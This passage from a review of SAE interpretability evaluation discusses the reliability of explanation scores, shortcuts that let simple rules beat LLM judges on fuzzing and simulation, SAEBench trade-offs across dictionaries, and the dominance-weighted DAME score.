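| Reordered | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.33 |
| Everything 0.6 lower | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0 |

In the middle row, the order of the features changes but the average score stays the same. The ICC is negative because it estimates the variance between features by taking the variance of the features' averages and subtracting the variance that noise alone would produce, which is larger here. In the last row, the order is unchanged, but every score drops by the same amount, and this version of the ICC counts that drop as noise. A low ICC can therefore mean that the ranking changed or only that the average moved.

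In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues reported ICCs for four explanation scores on SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied one factor at a time, using four text collections (C4, Wikipedia, GitHub code and the Pile, on which the SAEs were trained), five random draws of ten texts from the 100 that activate a feature most, two explainers, and three paraphrases of each explanation. Each table cell gives the Pythia figure first, then the Apertus figure.

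| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation made little difference to its simulation and detection scores, but drawing new texts reduced the ICC of simulation and purity to about zero. One Pythia feature fires on algebra, and all five draws produced almost the same explanation for it ("Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions" in three of them). Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Scoring therefore needs to be repeated to check whether it is reproducible,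 even when the explanations agree.

Fuzzing had a low ICC whichever factor changed, and van der Ben and colleagues call it unreliable. But their fuzzing scores averaged only about 0.55 on Pythia and 0.52 on Apertus, where guessing scores 0.5. Scores this close to chance leave few real differences between features to measure, so the low ICC may be due more to this implementation than to fuzzing in general. Their simulation results may also depend on the implementation, because the judge in the published prompt gives one number per text, although simulation normally requires one per token. A correlation over a few texts is much noisier than one over hundreds of tokens, so token-level simulation may be more repeatable than the table suggests.

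### What moved between draws

The near-zero ICCs for simulation come partly from shifts in the average, as in the last row of the three-feature example.

| Average score | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pythia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Simulation, Apertus | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| Detection, Pythia | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
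| Detection, Apertus | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Independent random variation between features can't explain the simulation averages. Each average covers at least 159 features, so such variation should move it by only 0.02 or 0.03, and the same pattern appears in two unrelated language models. Something that differs between draws must affect most features in the same way. One possibility is a shared random seed that picks texts of the same rank, in the same order, for every feature.

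The overlap between lists of top features is better evidence about rankings, because it doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount. Van der Ben and colleagues listed the ten highest-scoring features under each of two conditions, divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one, and compared the result with chance. Two random lists of ten from 239 features share 0.4 features on average.

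After a paraphrase, about nine of the top ten Pythia features for detection stayed the same. After a new draw, the overlap in the top ten for simulation was 0.8 times chance on Pythia and 1.0 times chance on Apertus. For detection, it was 2.1 and 1.0 times chance, but the detection score uses only 20 texts, so it changes in steps of 0.05 and many features tie. Fuzzing had the most overlap, with two or three of the ten features in common. On this evidence, someone who picks features to study by their simulation scores would pick an almost completely different set after a new draw.

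Changes between text collections are harder to interpret, because a feature may really behave differently on code and on encyclopaedia articles. The explainer described one Pythia feature in terms of bacteria and disease on ordinary web text, and in terms of computer viruses on GitHub. The two descriptions fit one broad concept. The explanations of an Apertus feature ranged from titles and headings to passive constructions and assembly language. That feature may be polysemantic, or the explainer may have found no pattern and described whatever the texts had in common. Such instability is a reason to look at the feature more closely, and averaging over text collections would hide it.

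### SAE design compared with everything else

Van der Ben and colleagues also scored three SAE designs and estimated how much each source contributed to the variance in scores. Design accounted for at most 3% of the variance in seven of the eight combinations of score and language model. The exception was detection on Apertus, where they report 11% in the main text and 15% in the appendix, and the choice of text collection accounted for about half.

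A gap between average scores can be misleading evidence that one SAE design is better than another. On Apertus, the BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.70 on detection, and the other two designs averaged 0.62. In the experiment on explainers, the same BatchTopK SAE averaged only 0.62, with the same explainer, judge and text collection. That experiment used its own random sample of features, but sampling should move the average by only about 0.01. Some other difference between the two set-ups apparently changed the score by as much as the gap between designs.

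These results are a strong reason not to compare explanation scores from different papers. They are less of a concern for comparisons within one paper, because the researchers use the same texts, explainer and judge for every SAE, so much of this variation cancels.

Jin and colleagues varied the judge, which the experiments did not do. When they replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5, the two models' scores correlated at above 0.81 for every training method they compared. They also had three people do the judge's task on 30 features. The people agreed with GPT-5-mini on 97.3% of individual predictions, but the correlation between their scores and the model's was only 0.74. With about 15 texts per feature, a few disagreements are enough to change which features score highest.

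### Why an average can be stable when rankings are not

Chanin got a much more reassuring result in May 2026. He kept the set-up fixed and ran SAEBench's explanation score five times on one Gemma Scope SAE, with a new random seed and 1,000 new random features each time. The five scores averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Using the same 1,000 features every time reduced the standard deviation to 0.002, but made little or no difference for the three other SAEs he tested.

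Both studies can be right, because they measured different things. If repeated scores of a single feature have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average over 1,000 features has a standard deviation of $0.1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.003, as long as the errors are independent. The average would be this stable even if every feature's rank were random. The detection averages in the table above behave this way, and SAEBench's score is a form of detection. The simulation averages don't, because the shifts between draws affected most features at once, and such errors don't average out.

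From the standard deviation $s$, Chanin calculates how far apart two SAEs must score, with one run each, before the difference is unlikely to be noise:

$$t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2}\approx 3.93\,s .$$

The threshold includes a factor of $\sqrt2$ because both scores are noisy, and it uses $t_{0.025,4}=2.78$ instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$. For the explanation score, the threshold is 0.016, or about 0.006 with five runs of each SAE. For targeted probe perturbation with the standard ten deletions, the threshold is about 0.04, which is larger than the SAE's score of 0.025.

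### Telling similar SAEs apart

A threshold of 0.016 covers only the noise in scoring. Random variation in training also affects comparisons between designs. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of nested groups sampled at each training step. He trained each version from three random seeds and scored it at nine points during training. For each of 34 scores, he split the variance into differences between versions, between seeds, and between points in the same training run.

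In simulations of pure noise, differences between versions accounted for more than 20% of the variance less than once in a thousand trials. Seven of the 34 scores passed this mark:

| Score | Share of variance due to version |
|---|---|
| Share of features that ever fire | 0.78 |
| Three measures of reconstruction | 0.39–0.40 |
| Probing on 113 datasets, one feature | 0.27 |
| Probing on 113 datasets, five features | 0.25 |
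| RAVEL (preserving other attributes) | 0.25 |

The explanation score, at 0.16, gave only weak evidence of a difference. SAEBench's original probing test, which uses five datasets, was at 0.05 with one feature, so using many more datasets seems to help. For nine of the scores, a different one of the four versions scored best with each training seed. This would happen 38% of the time if the best version were random, so it isn't surprising on its own. But it means that a paper with one training run per version could easily report a best version that would change with another seed.

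Most of the scores that best separate similar SAEs don't measure anything about concepts. An SAE with slightly better reconstruction is easy to identify, but the theory and the synthetic tests showed that it may not have purer features.

The scores were more correlated with one another when the SAEs were very different. Among BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with an L0 of 50 or 100, the average rank correlation between pairs of informative scores was 0.44, compared with 0.08 among the four similar versions. But the differences between these SAEs' explanation scores were only 1.8 times as large as the score's fluctuation during training, compared with 14 times for explained variance and 5 to 7 times for probing on 113 datasets.

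Some scores also fell as training continued. With 50 or more deletions, scores for targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal fell for all four of these SAEs. With the standard ten deletions, spurious correlation removal still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.07 and 0.03 per billion tokens. The explanation score, probing and RAVEL's measure of preserved attributes all rose. The two tests whose scores fell also often failed to match the known features in synthetic data, which makes it more likely that the tests are flawed, although more training might instead have made the SAEs worse at separating concepts.

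### Scoring well without the explanation

Repeating a measurement can't reveal a flaw that every run shares, because the flaw adds no variance. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found such a flaw in fuzzing scores on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features with explanations and scores. In fuzzing, the judge checks whether marked tokens fit the explanation. Chen's main sample has 1,001 stored runs for 500 random features of a GPT-2 small SAE. Each run typically has 20 texts that activate the feature and 5 that don't.

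The number of marked tokens reveals which texts are activating. In an activating text, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest one. A non-activating text has no active tokens, so the software marks random ones. The number it marks is the average number of active tokens in the activating texts, rounded up, and this average includes tokens too weak to be marked. For example, if each activating text has three active tokens with strengths 10, 2 and 1, only the first is marked, but each non-activating text gets three marks.

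On average, activating texts had 1.9 marks and non-activating texts had 3.6. Chen tested a rule that is given the number of marks in the non-activating texts and labels any text with a different number as activating. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of text, was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges. The rule is always right about non-activating texts and wrong only about the 6% of activating texts that have the same number of marks, which gives (1 + 0.94)/2 = 0.97.

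The number of marks could be considered part of the answer key, so Chen tried rules that use only what is visible in the run. Under one rule, the answer is "yes" if a text has fewer marks than the most heavily marked text in the run. This rule scored 0.905, and on 500 new features it scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the judges. With only 27 runs on a small sample of Gemma-2-2B features, its advantage over the judges was too uncertain to confirm.

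The position of the marks also reveals the answer. Each text is a window of 17 tokens, usually with the strongest activation in the middle. The rule "yes if the middle token is marked" scored 0.979. This score is partly due to a fixed random seed, which puts the marks in the same places in every non-activating text with the same number of marks. If the marks were placed at random in each text, the rule would score 0.880, which is still higher than the judges' scores. Jedryszek and Crook had already found the same kind of clue in the intruder task for proteins.

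Simulation has a similar problem. On these windows, predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.73 with the real activations. In OpenAI's 2023 data, the clue is the mixture of strongly activating and random texts. Chen splits a simulation score into two parts:

$$r = r_{\text{tokens}}\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)}\;+\;r_{\text{texts}}\sqrt{B\hat B} .$$

Here $r_{\text{tokens}}$ is the correlation between predicted and real activations after subtracting each text's average, and $r_{\text{texts}}$ is the correlation between the texts' averages. $B$ is the share of the variance in real activations that lies between texts, and $\hat B$ is the same share for the predictions. A predictor that gives every token its text's true average has $r_{\text{tokens}}=0$ and $r_{\text{texts}}=\hat B=1$, so it scores $\sqrt{B}$. Over 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, this predictor scored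 0.288 on average, while GPT-4 with an explanation scored 0.160. Picking out the right texts is a legitimate use of an explanation, but a single correlation doesn't show whether the judge could also pick out the right tokens.

### Whether judges use the shortcuts

A rule that beats the judges shows that the items are easy to solve without the explanation, but the judges may not have solved them that way. To test whether they had, Chen gave each non-activating text the marks of an activating one, which reduced both mark rules' scores to about 0.5. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original judges, scored 0.861 with the old marks, and its score changed by only 0.001 with the new ones, so it had evidently not relied on the marks. This agrees with Paulo and colleagues' finding that random explanations reduce fuzzing scores to chance.

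The other main judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have used the position clue. Within a single run, it accepted activating texts 24 percentage points less often when their middle token was unmarked. Llama's acceptance rate fell by only 4 points on the same texts, which suggests that they weren't simply harder to judge. Google had retired the model, so Chen could not rerun it with the new marks.

For simulation, Chen removed the position clue by cutting new 64-token windows at random places, and compared real explanations with shuffled ones, in which each feature gets another feature's explanation. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text, had an average correlation of 0.331 when given real explanations and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B had 0.194 with real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Differences between tokens in the same text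 accounted for 0.285 of Jev's 0.331. A score can therefore depend almost entirely on the explanation when the items allow no shortcut.

The level of the score still depended on the items, with Jev scoring 0.478 on Neuronpedia's windows and 0.331 on the new ones. The position clue did not cause this difference. In a separate experiment, shortening the windows from 64 tokens to 17 raised Jev's score by 0.084, while centring them on the strongest activation lowered it by 0.006.

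Chen concludes that little can be learned about the explanations from the levels of these scores, but does not claim that published rankings are wrong. On 49 features, Jev's scores on the two kinds of window had a rank correlation of 0.73, and a test planned in advance did not show that the position clue had reordered the features. The test may have been too weak to detect a reordering. This remains unknown because when Chen deliberately added a position clue to some features, the scores rose but the order hardly changed.

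The evidence about dictionaries comes from one pair of Gemma Scope SAEs. The wider SAE's published fuzzing score was 0.76 and the narrower's was 0.73. Replacing the marks changed the gap between the two SAEs by only 0.004, so the marks don't explain the published result. But in Chen's rerun, the narrower SAE scored 0.025 higher even with the original marks, and the uncertainty range for the gap included zero, so the rerun doesn't confirm the published order, though that order may be correct.

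### What a comparison should report

The number of draws a comparison needs depends on its claim. If the ICC for one draw is known, a standard formula gives the ICC for the average of $m$ draws:

$$\frac{m\,\mathrm{ICC}}{1+(m-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}} .$$

For detection on Pythia, averaging five draws would raise the reliability from 0.18 to 0.52, just above the minimum of 0.5 that van der Ben and colleagues recommend. On Apertus, reaching that minimum would take 14 draws. A claim about the average of 1,000 features needs far fewer draws, but if the claim is about a design, it needs more than one training run. For simulation, more draws won't fix the ranking until researchers find out why the averages shift.

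Van der Ben and colleagues also suggest that lists of top features should overlap at least twice as much as they would by chance. This threshold is too lenient, because with 250 features, lists of ten could meet it while sharing fewer than one feature on average.

Researchers should also keep the items fixed where possible. Comparisons of explainers or judges can use the same features and texts. Two dictionaries have different features, so the texts must differ, but the text collection, window length, number of texts and marking procedure can stay the same. Van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to report the text collection, how they chose examples, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. Researchers should also report the judge and the window length, given how much window length changed Jev's scores.

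A judge given shuffled explanations shows how well it can score without the right one, and the best rule that ignores explanations gives the highest score possible without any. Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best such rule on the same items and the score with a shuffled explanation does not. SAEBench's explanation score doesn't show the judge any marks, so rules based on marks don't apply to it. But always answering that the feature doesn't fire scores 0.714, so Chanin's average of 0.839 is a gain of only 0.125 out of a possible 0.29.

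The stored fuzzing scores don't meet Chen's standard, even though Llama's score hardly changed after the shortcut was removed. When a simple rule outscores the judges, rebuilding the items, as Chen did with the marks, is better than reporting the rule's score and leaving readers to guess whether the judges used the rule.

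## Trade-offs across released dictionaries

If one dictionary scores higher than another by more than noise can explain, the cause could be design, width, sparsity or accuracy. To separate these causes, researchers need many SAEs that differ in one respect at a time. Karvonen and colleagues trained such a set for SAEBench, and later studies have relied on it heavily.

### Better reconstruction and the other scores

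The set has more than 200 SAEs, all trained on the same data in the same order. It combines seven designs with three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features) and six target values of L0, from 20 to 640. Half are for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and half are for a middle layer of Pythia-160M.

SAEBench's eight scores cover reconstruction, explanations, k-sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL, the two deletion tests and unlearning. In the unlearning test, researchers set biology-related features to negative values whenever they fire. The score is based on how far the model's accuracy falls on questions about dangerous biology while staying above 99% on unrelated subjects.

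Developers of new SAE designs had mostly tried to improve reconstruction at a given L0. Karvonen and colleagues consider this necessary but not sufficient. In their extreme example, an SAE of unlimited width could have a separate feature for every possible input, so it would reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1 but explain nothing.

At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed best, followed by Top-K, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. The ranking differed on other scores. Matryoshka SAEs were fifth in reconstruction, but at an L0 of 40 to 200 they were best on five of the eight scores: absorption, probing, RAVEL and both deletion tests. P-anneal SAEs consistently had less absorption than Gated SAEs, which reconstructed better.

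Some of Matryoshka's five wins are weaker evidence than others. Chanin advises against using either deletion test, and found that two single runs of the original one-feature probing test must differ by at least 0.035 for the gap to be reliable. The absorption and RAVEL results are stronger evidence, and the synthetic tests by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso support them. On Pythia-160M, however, Matryoshka's advantage in removing spurious correlations disappeared.

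Changing the sparsity or width of an SAE also improves some scores and worsens others:

| Score | At lower L0 | At greater width |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Worse | Better |
| Explanation score | Often better | Better |
| k-sparse probing | Often best at moderate L0 | Little change |
| Spurious correlation removal | Often best at moderate L0 | Worse for most designs |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Worse | Worse in Gemma Scope |

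Absorption also gets worse in both directions. Width had the same effects in Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million features. Spurious correlation removal still got worse with width for most designs when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of deleted features from 5 to 500, so the decline may not be only because 20 features are a smaller share of a wider dictionary. They suspect that feature splitting or absorption is the cause. They trained all their SAEs on the same amount of data, so the wider ones may also have been less fully trained.

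They suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise and advise against combining the scores into one, because any weights would be arbitrary. Some developers now limit their claims accordingly. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) presents a design with better reconstruction and checks that a probe using the whole dictionary doesn't lose accuracy, but it doesn't claim that interpretability improves. Such a probe can combine thousands of features, so it wouldn't show whether a concept has its own feature.

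Across 246 SAEBench SAEs, Zhang and Wang found a rank correlation of −0.66 between reconstruction and explanation scores, and −0.88 among the narrowest SAEs. They infer that improving one score in a narrow SAE requires lowering the other. But L0 varied widely among these SAEs, and raising it improves reconstruction while often lowering explanation scores. Greater width improves both scores, so the trade-off between them is not fixed.

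RAVEL scores, in contrast, correlated at 0.97 with reconstruction among SAEs of the same width and language model. A likely reason is that the RAVEL test discards whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, so an inaccurate SAE damages the model's activations before anyone edits a feature.

### A consistency test for the scores

In May 2026, Mencattini and colleagues used SAEBench's published results to test the scores themselves. They compared pairs of SAEs in which one was lower on L0 or error and no higher on the other. Their theorem implies that greater purity requires a higher rate or more distortion, so they expect this SAE to be the more polysemantic one. If it gets the purer score instead, they count the pair as inverted. They reason that a valid score would invert no pairs, while a random one would invert half.

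| Score | Pairs inverted, Top-K | Pairs inverted, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | 89% | 99% |
| Unlearning | 76% | 79% |
| RAVEL, overall | 73% | 86% |
| Spurious correlation removal | 61% | 86% |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 53% | 86% |
| RAVEL, preserving other attributes | 52% | 78% |
| Absorption | 48% | 77% |
| Feature splitting | 44% | 41% |
| k-sparse probing | 35% | 71% |

Sparse probing did best on Top-K SAEs, but only feature splitting did better than chance on both SAE designs. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that no widely used score clearly tracks polysemanticity, and that explanation scores, which take the most compute, perform worst.

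The theorem concerns only the purest SAE possible within each pair of limits, so it does not justify this test, and even random scores could not contradict it. Suppose SAE A has an L0 of 40, an error of 0.2 and a true polysemanticity of 0.1, while SAE B has an L0 of 80, an error of 0.3 and a true polysemanticity of 0.3. A would score as purer under a perfect measurement, and the test would count the pair as inverted. But the theorem still holds, because A also meets B's looser limits, so the purest SAE within those limits has a polysemanticity of at most 0.1.

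The test therefore also requires that each trained SAE be about as pure as its L0 and error allow, which is doubtful because the training loss does not reward purity. For example, a finished Top-K SAE has the same L0 as a half-trained version of itself and a lower error, so by this test the finished one should be more polysemantic. In his audit of SAEBench, Chanin assumes the opposite, that a good score should improve during training. The explanation score would pass his check and fail this test, while a score that falls during training would do the reverse.

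The choice of pairs also matters. Among SAEs of the same design, width and layer, a lower L0 normally means a higher error, so few such pairs qualify. Most qualifying pairs must therefore compare a wider dictionary with a narrower one, unless the SAEs differ in layer or amount of training. Explanation scores rise with width, which could produce many of the inversions. But width can't explain all the results. Absorption gets worse in wider Top-K SAEs, so if width were the only cause, absorption should have passed the test easily, yet it inverted 48% of pairs.

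### Whether sparser features are easier to explain

Features of wider and sparser dictionaries may be easier to describe, as the explanation scores suggest. In an SAE with 65,536 features and an L0 of 40, the average feature fires on 0.06% of tokens. With 4,096 features and an L0 of 160, it fires on 3.9%, so it could respond to many more kinds of text.

This is compatible with the theory, because an explanation score depends on what activates a feature, while Mencattini and colleagues' $P$ depends on what the feature writes. Absorption can produce a feature that has a simple trigger but writes more than one concept. The feature for "short", for example, writes both the word and its first letter. If wide, sparse dictionaries have many such features, they could have both higher explanation scores and a higher $P$. The explanation score would then be a poor measure of $P$ but could still be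 accurate about triggers.

Part of the improvement may come from the test, though, because random texts rarely reveal that an explanation of a rare feature is inexact. A test that compares a feature's strong activations with its weaker ones avoids this problem.

### Five criteria for a dictionary

Zhang and Wang proposed such a test in October 2026 as part of a broader framework. They want to make a model's output traceable to units people can understand, which depends on the dictionary as a whole. Four of their five criteria follow from the ideal that features and concepts match one to one. The fifth is sparsity, which they add because nobody can follow an explanation with a thousand terms, even if each term is clear.

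| Criterion | Requirement | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | No two features represent the same concept | Pairs of decoder directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 |
| Completeness | Every concept has a feature | Reconstruction error |
| Monosemanticity | Every feature represents one concept | DAME |
| No dead units | Every feature fires on something | Share of features that almost never fire |
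| Sparsity | Few features are active per input | L0 |

Reconstruction error is a weak measure of completeness, as the synthetic tests showed.

Redundancy here refers to duplicate decoder directions, because training already discourages duplicate encoders. If two features always fire together at the same strength, a single feature that writes the sum of their directions can replace them, which lowers L0 without changing the reconstruction. Merging two features that write the same direction on different inputs would not lower L0.

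Developers often track dead features, sparsity and error during training and hope that monosemanticity improves as these measures do. Zhang and Wang combined the three measures into one ranking. Its correlation with their monosemanticity score was only 0.36 across all the features they tested, but 0.71 across the most dominant quarter of those features.

### Dominance and the DAME score

The dominance of feature $i$ on input $x$ is its share of the total activation,

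$$\rho_i(x)=\frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|},$$

and Zhang and Wang average this over inputs. If all features were used equally, any ten would supply 0.24% of the activation in a dictionary of 4,096 and even less in a wider one, far below the median of 7.8% for the ten that fire most often. In some SAEs, those ten supply more than 30%.

Zhang and Wang found that sparser SAEs tend to have more dominant features, and they ask whether sparsity really breaks activations into finer parts. Part of this trend is expected because each feature's share grows when fewer features are active. Ten features that fire on every input at average strength supply 10% of the activation when L0 is 100 and 50% when it is 20. A large share of the activation doesn't prove that a feature has a large effect on the model's output. Showing that would require an intervention.

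Their score, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), works as follows:

1. They run the SAE on short sequences of 16 tokens, typically 1,600 of them, and calculate each feature's average dominance.
2. They keep the features that fire in at least 80 sequences, sort them by dominance and draw 20 from each quarter.
3. For each feature, a language model sees the 20 sequences that activate it most, without the activation strengths, and writes an explanation of at most 15 words.
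4. From the remaining sequences, they form three groups of 20 with high, medium and low activation.
5. The language model sees the explanation and one sequence from each group, and ranks the three by how strongly they activate the feature. It does this 20 times, and the score is the share of rankings that are entirely correct.

The second step excludes most features in a wide, sparse dictionary. A feature that fires in 80 of the 1,600 sequences is active on at least 0.3% of tokens, about five times the average rate for an SAE with 65,536 features and an L0 of 40. At most a fifth of that SAE's features can fire that often, so even DAME's "least dominant" quarter consists of fairly common features.

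The word limit is there to stop the explainer from listing several unrelated triggers. It did not work as intended, since the explanations averaged about 23 words.

A monosemantic feature can also get a low score. Suppose a feature always fires at about the same strength when its concept is present. The judge can identify the weakest sequence but has to guess the order of the other two, so it is right half the time. Suppose another feature fires strongly on Arabic text and moderately on lists of car prices, but its explanation mentions only Arabic. The judge can identify the strongest sequence but may have to guess the order of the other two, and again scores 50%. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that DAME tests how well an explanation predicts activation and doesn't count a feature's concepts.

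### Dominant features

On average, the most dominant quarter of features scored 2.3 percentage points lower on DAME than the rest. The gap remained when Zhang and Wang asked for longer explanations, compared features that fire equally often, or used a stronger explainer and judge on six of the SAEs.

They also trained 105 SAEs on synthetic data with 128 known concepts. For each feature, they measured how much better its activity tracked its best-matching concept than the second-best. This margin was significantly smaller for dominant features in 71 of the SAEs. This is better evidence that dominant features mix concepts than the DAME gap is, because it doesn't depend on explanations or a judge.

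Dominant features are also more redundant. In the median SAE, a feature in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature. Near-duplicates are still uncommon, and between 0.2% and 3.8% of the features in the top quarter had one, depending on the design. But among the ten most dominant features, 21% to 40% had a near-duplicate within the top quarter.

P-anneal SAEs had the highest average DAME score, 69.5%, but were second to last in reconstruction at low L0 in SAEBench. Sparsity had little clear effect on DAME. Zhang and Wang calculated 88 correlations between L0 and DAME, each for one combination of SAE family, design and width. Sparser SAEs scored higher in 60% of them, but only 3.4% of the correlations were statistically significant, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. This gives some support to the suspicion that easy random texts account for part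 of sparser SAEs' better explanation scores. But each correlation covers only a few SAEs, and DAME excludes the rare features that might benefit most from sparsity.

### When the weighting changes the ranking

Zhang and Wang propose replacing the usual plain average with one that weights each feature's score $s_i$ by its average dominance $\bar\rho_i$:

$$\frac{\sum_i \bar\rho_i\, s_i}{\sum_i \bar\rho_i}.$$

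The table applies both methods to two dictionaries, using the average scores that Zhang and Wang report for each dictionary's design. The activation shares are illustrative but realistic, since about 27% of the features in the median SAE supply 90% of all activation.

| Quarter, by dominance | Share of activation | Top-K | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 59.2 | 60.5 |
| Second | 7% | 64.4 | 60.8 |
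| Third | 2% | 64.0 | 61.9 |
| Fourth | 1% | 64.6 | 62.1 |
| **Equal weights** | | **63.1** | **61.3** |
| **Dominance weights** | | **59.7** | **60.6** |

The Top-K dictionary ranks first with equal weights, but the ReLU dictionary does with dominance weights. The ranking changes once the first quarter supplies more than about two thirds of the activation.

Dominance weighting also makes the score noisier, because the score then depends mostly on 20 of the 80 sampled features. With 20 questions per feature, the judge's random errors alone give the weighted score a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the plain average. A gap of 0.9 points, as in the last row, could therefore easily be due to chance if it were between two individual dictionaries.

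The better weighting depends on how the dictionary will be used. Breaking down a typical activation into understandable parts mostly involves dominant features, so their scores should count for more. Someone looking for a rare feature, such as one for deception, would learn little from a score that gives rare features almost no weight.
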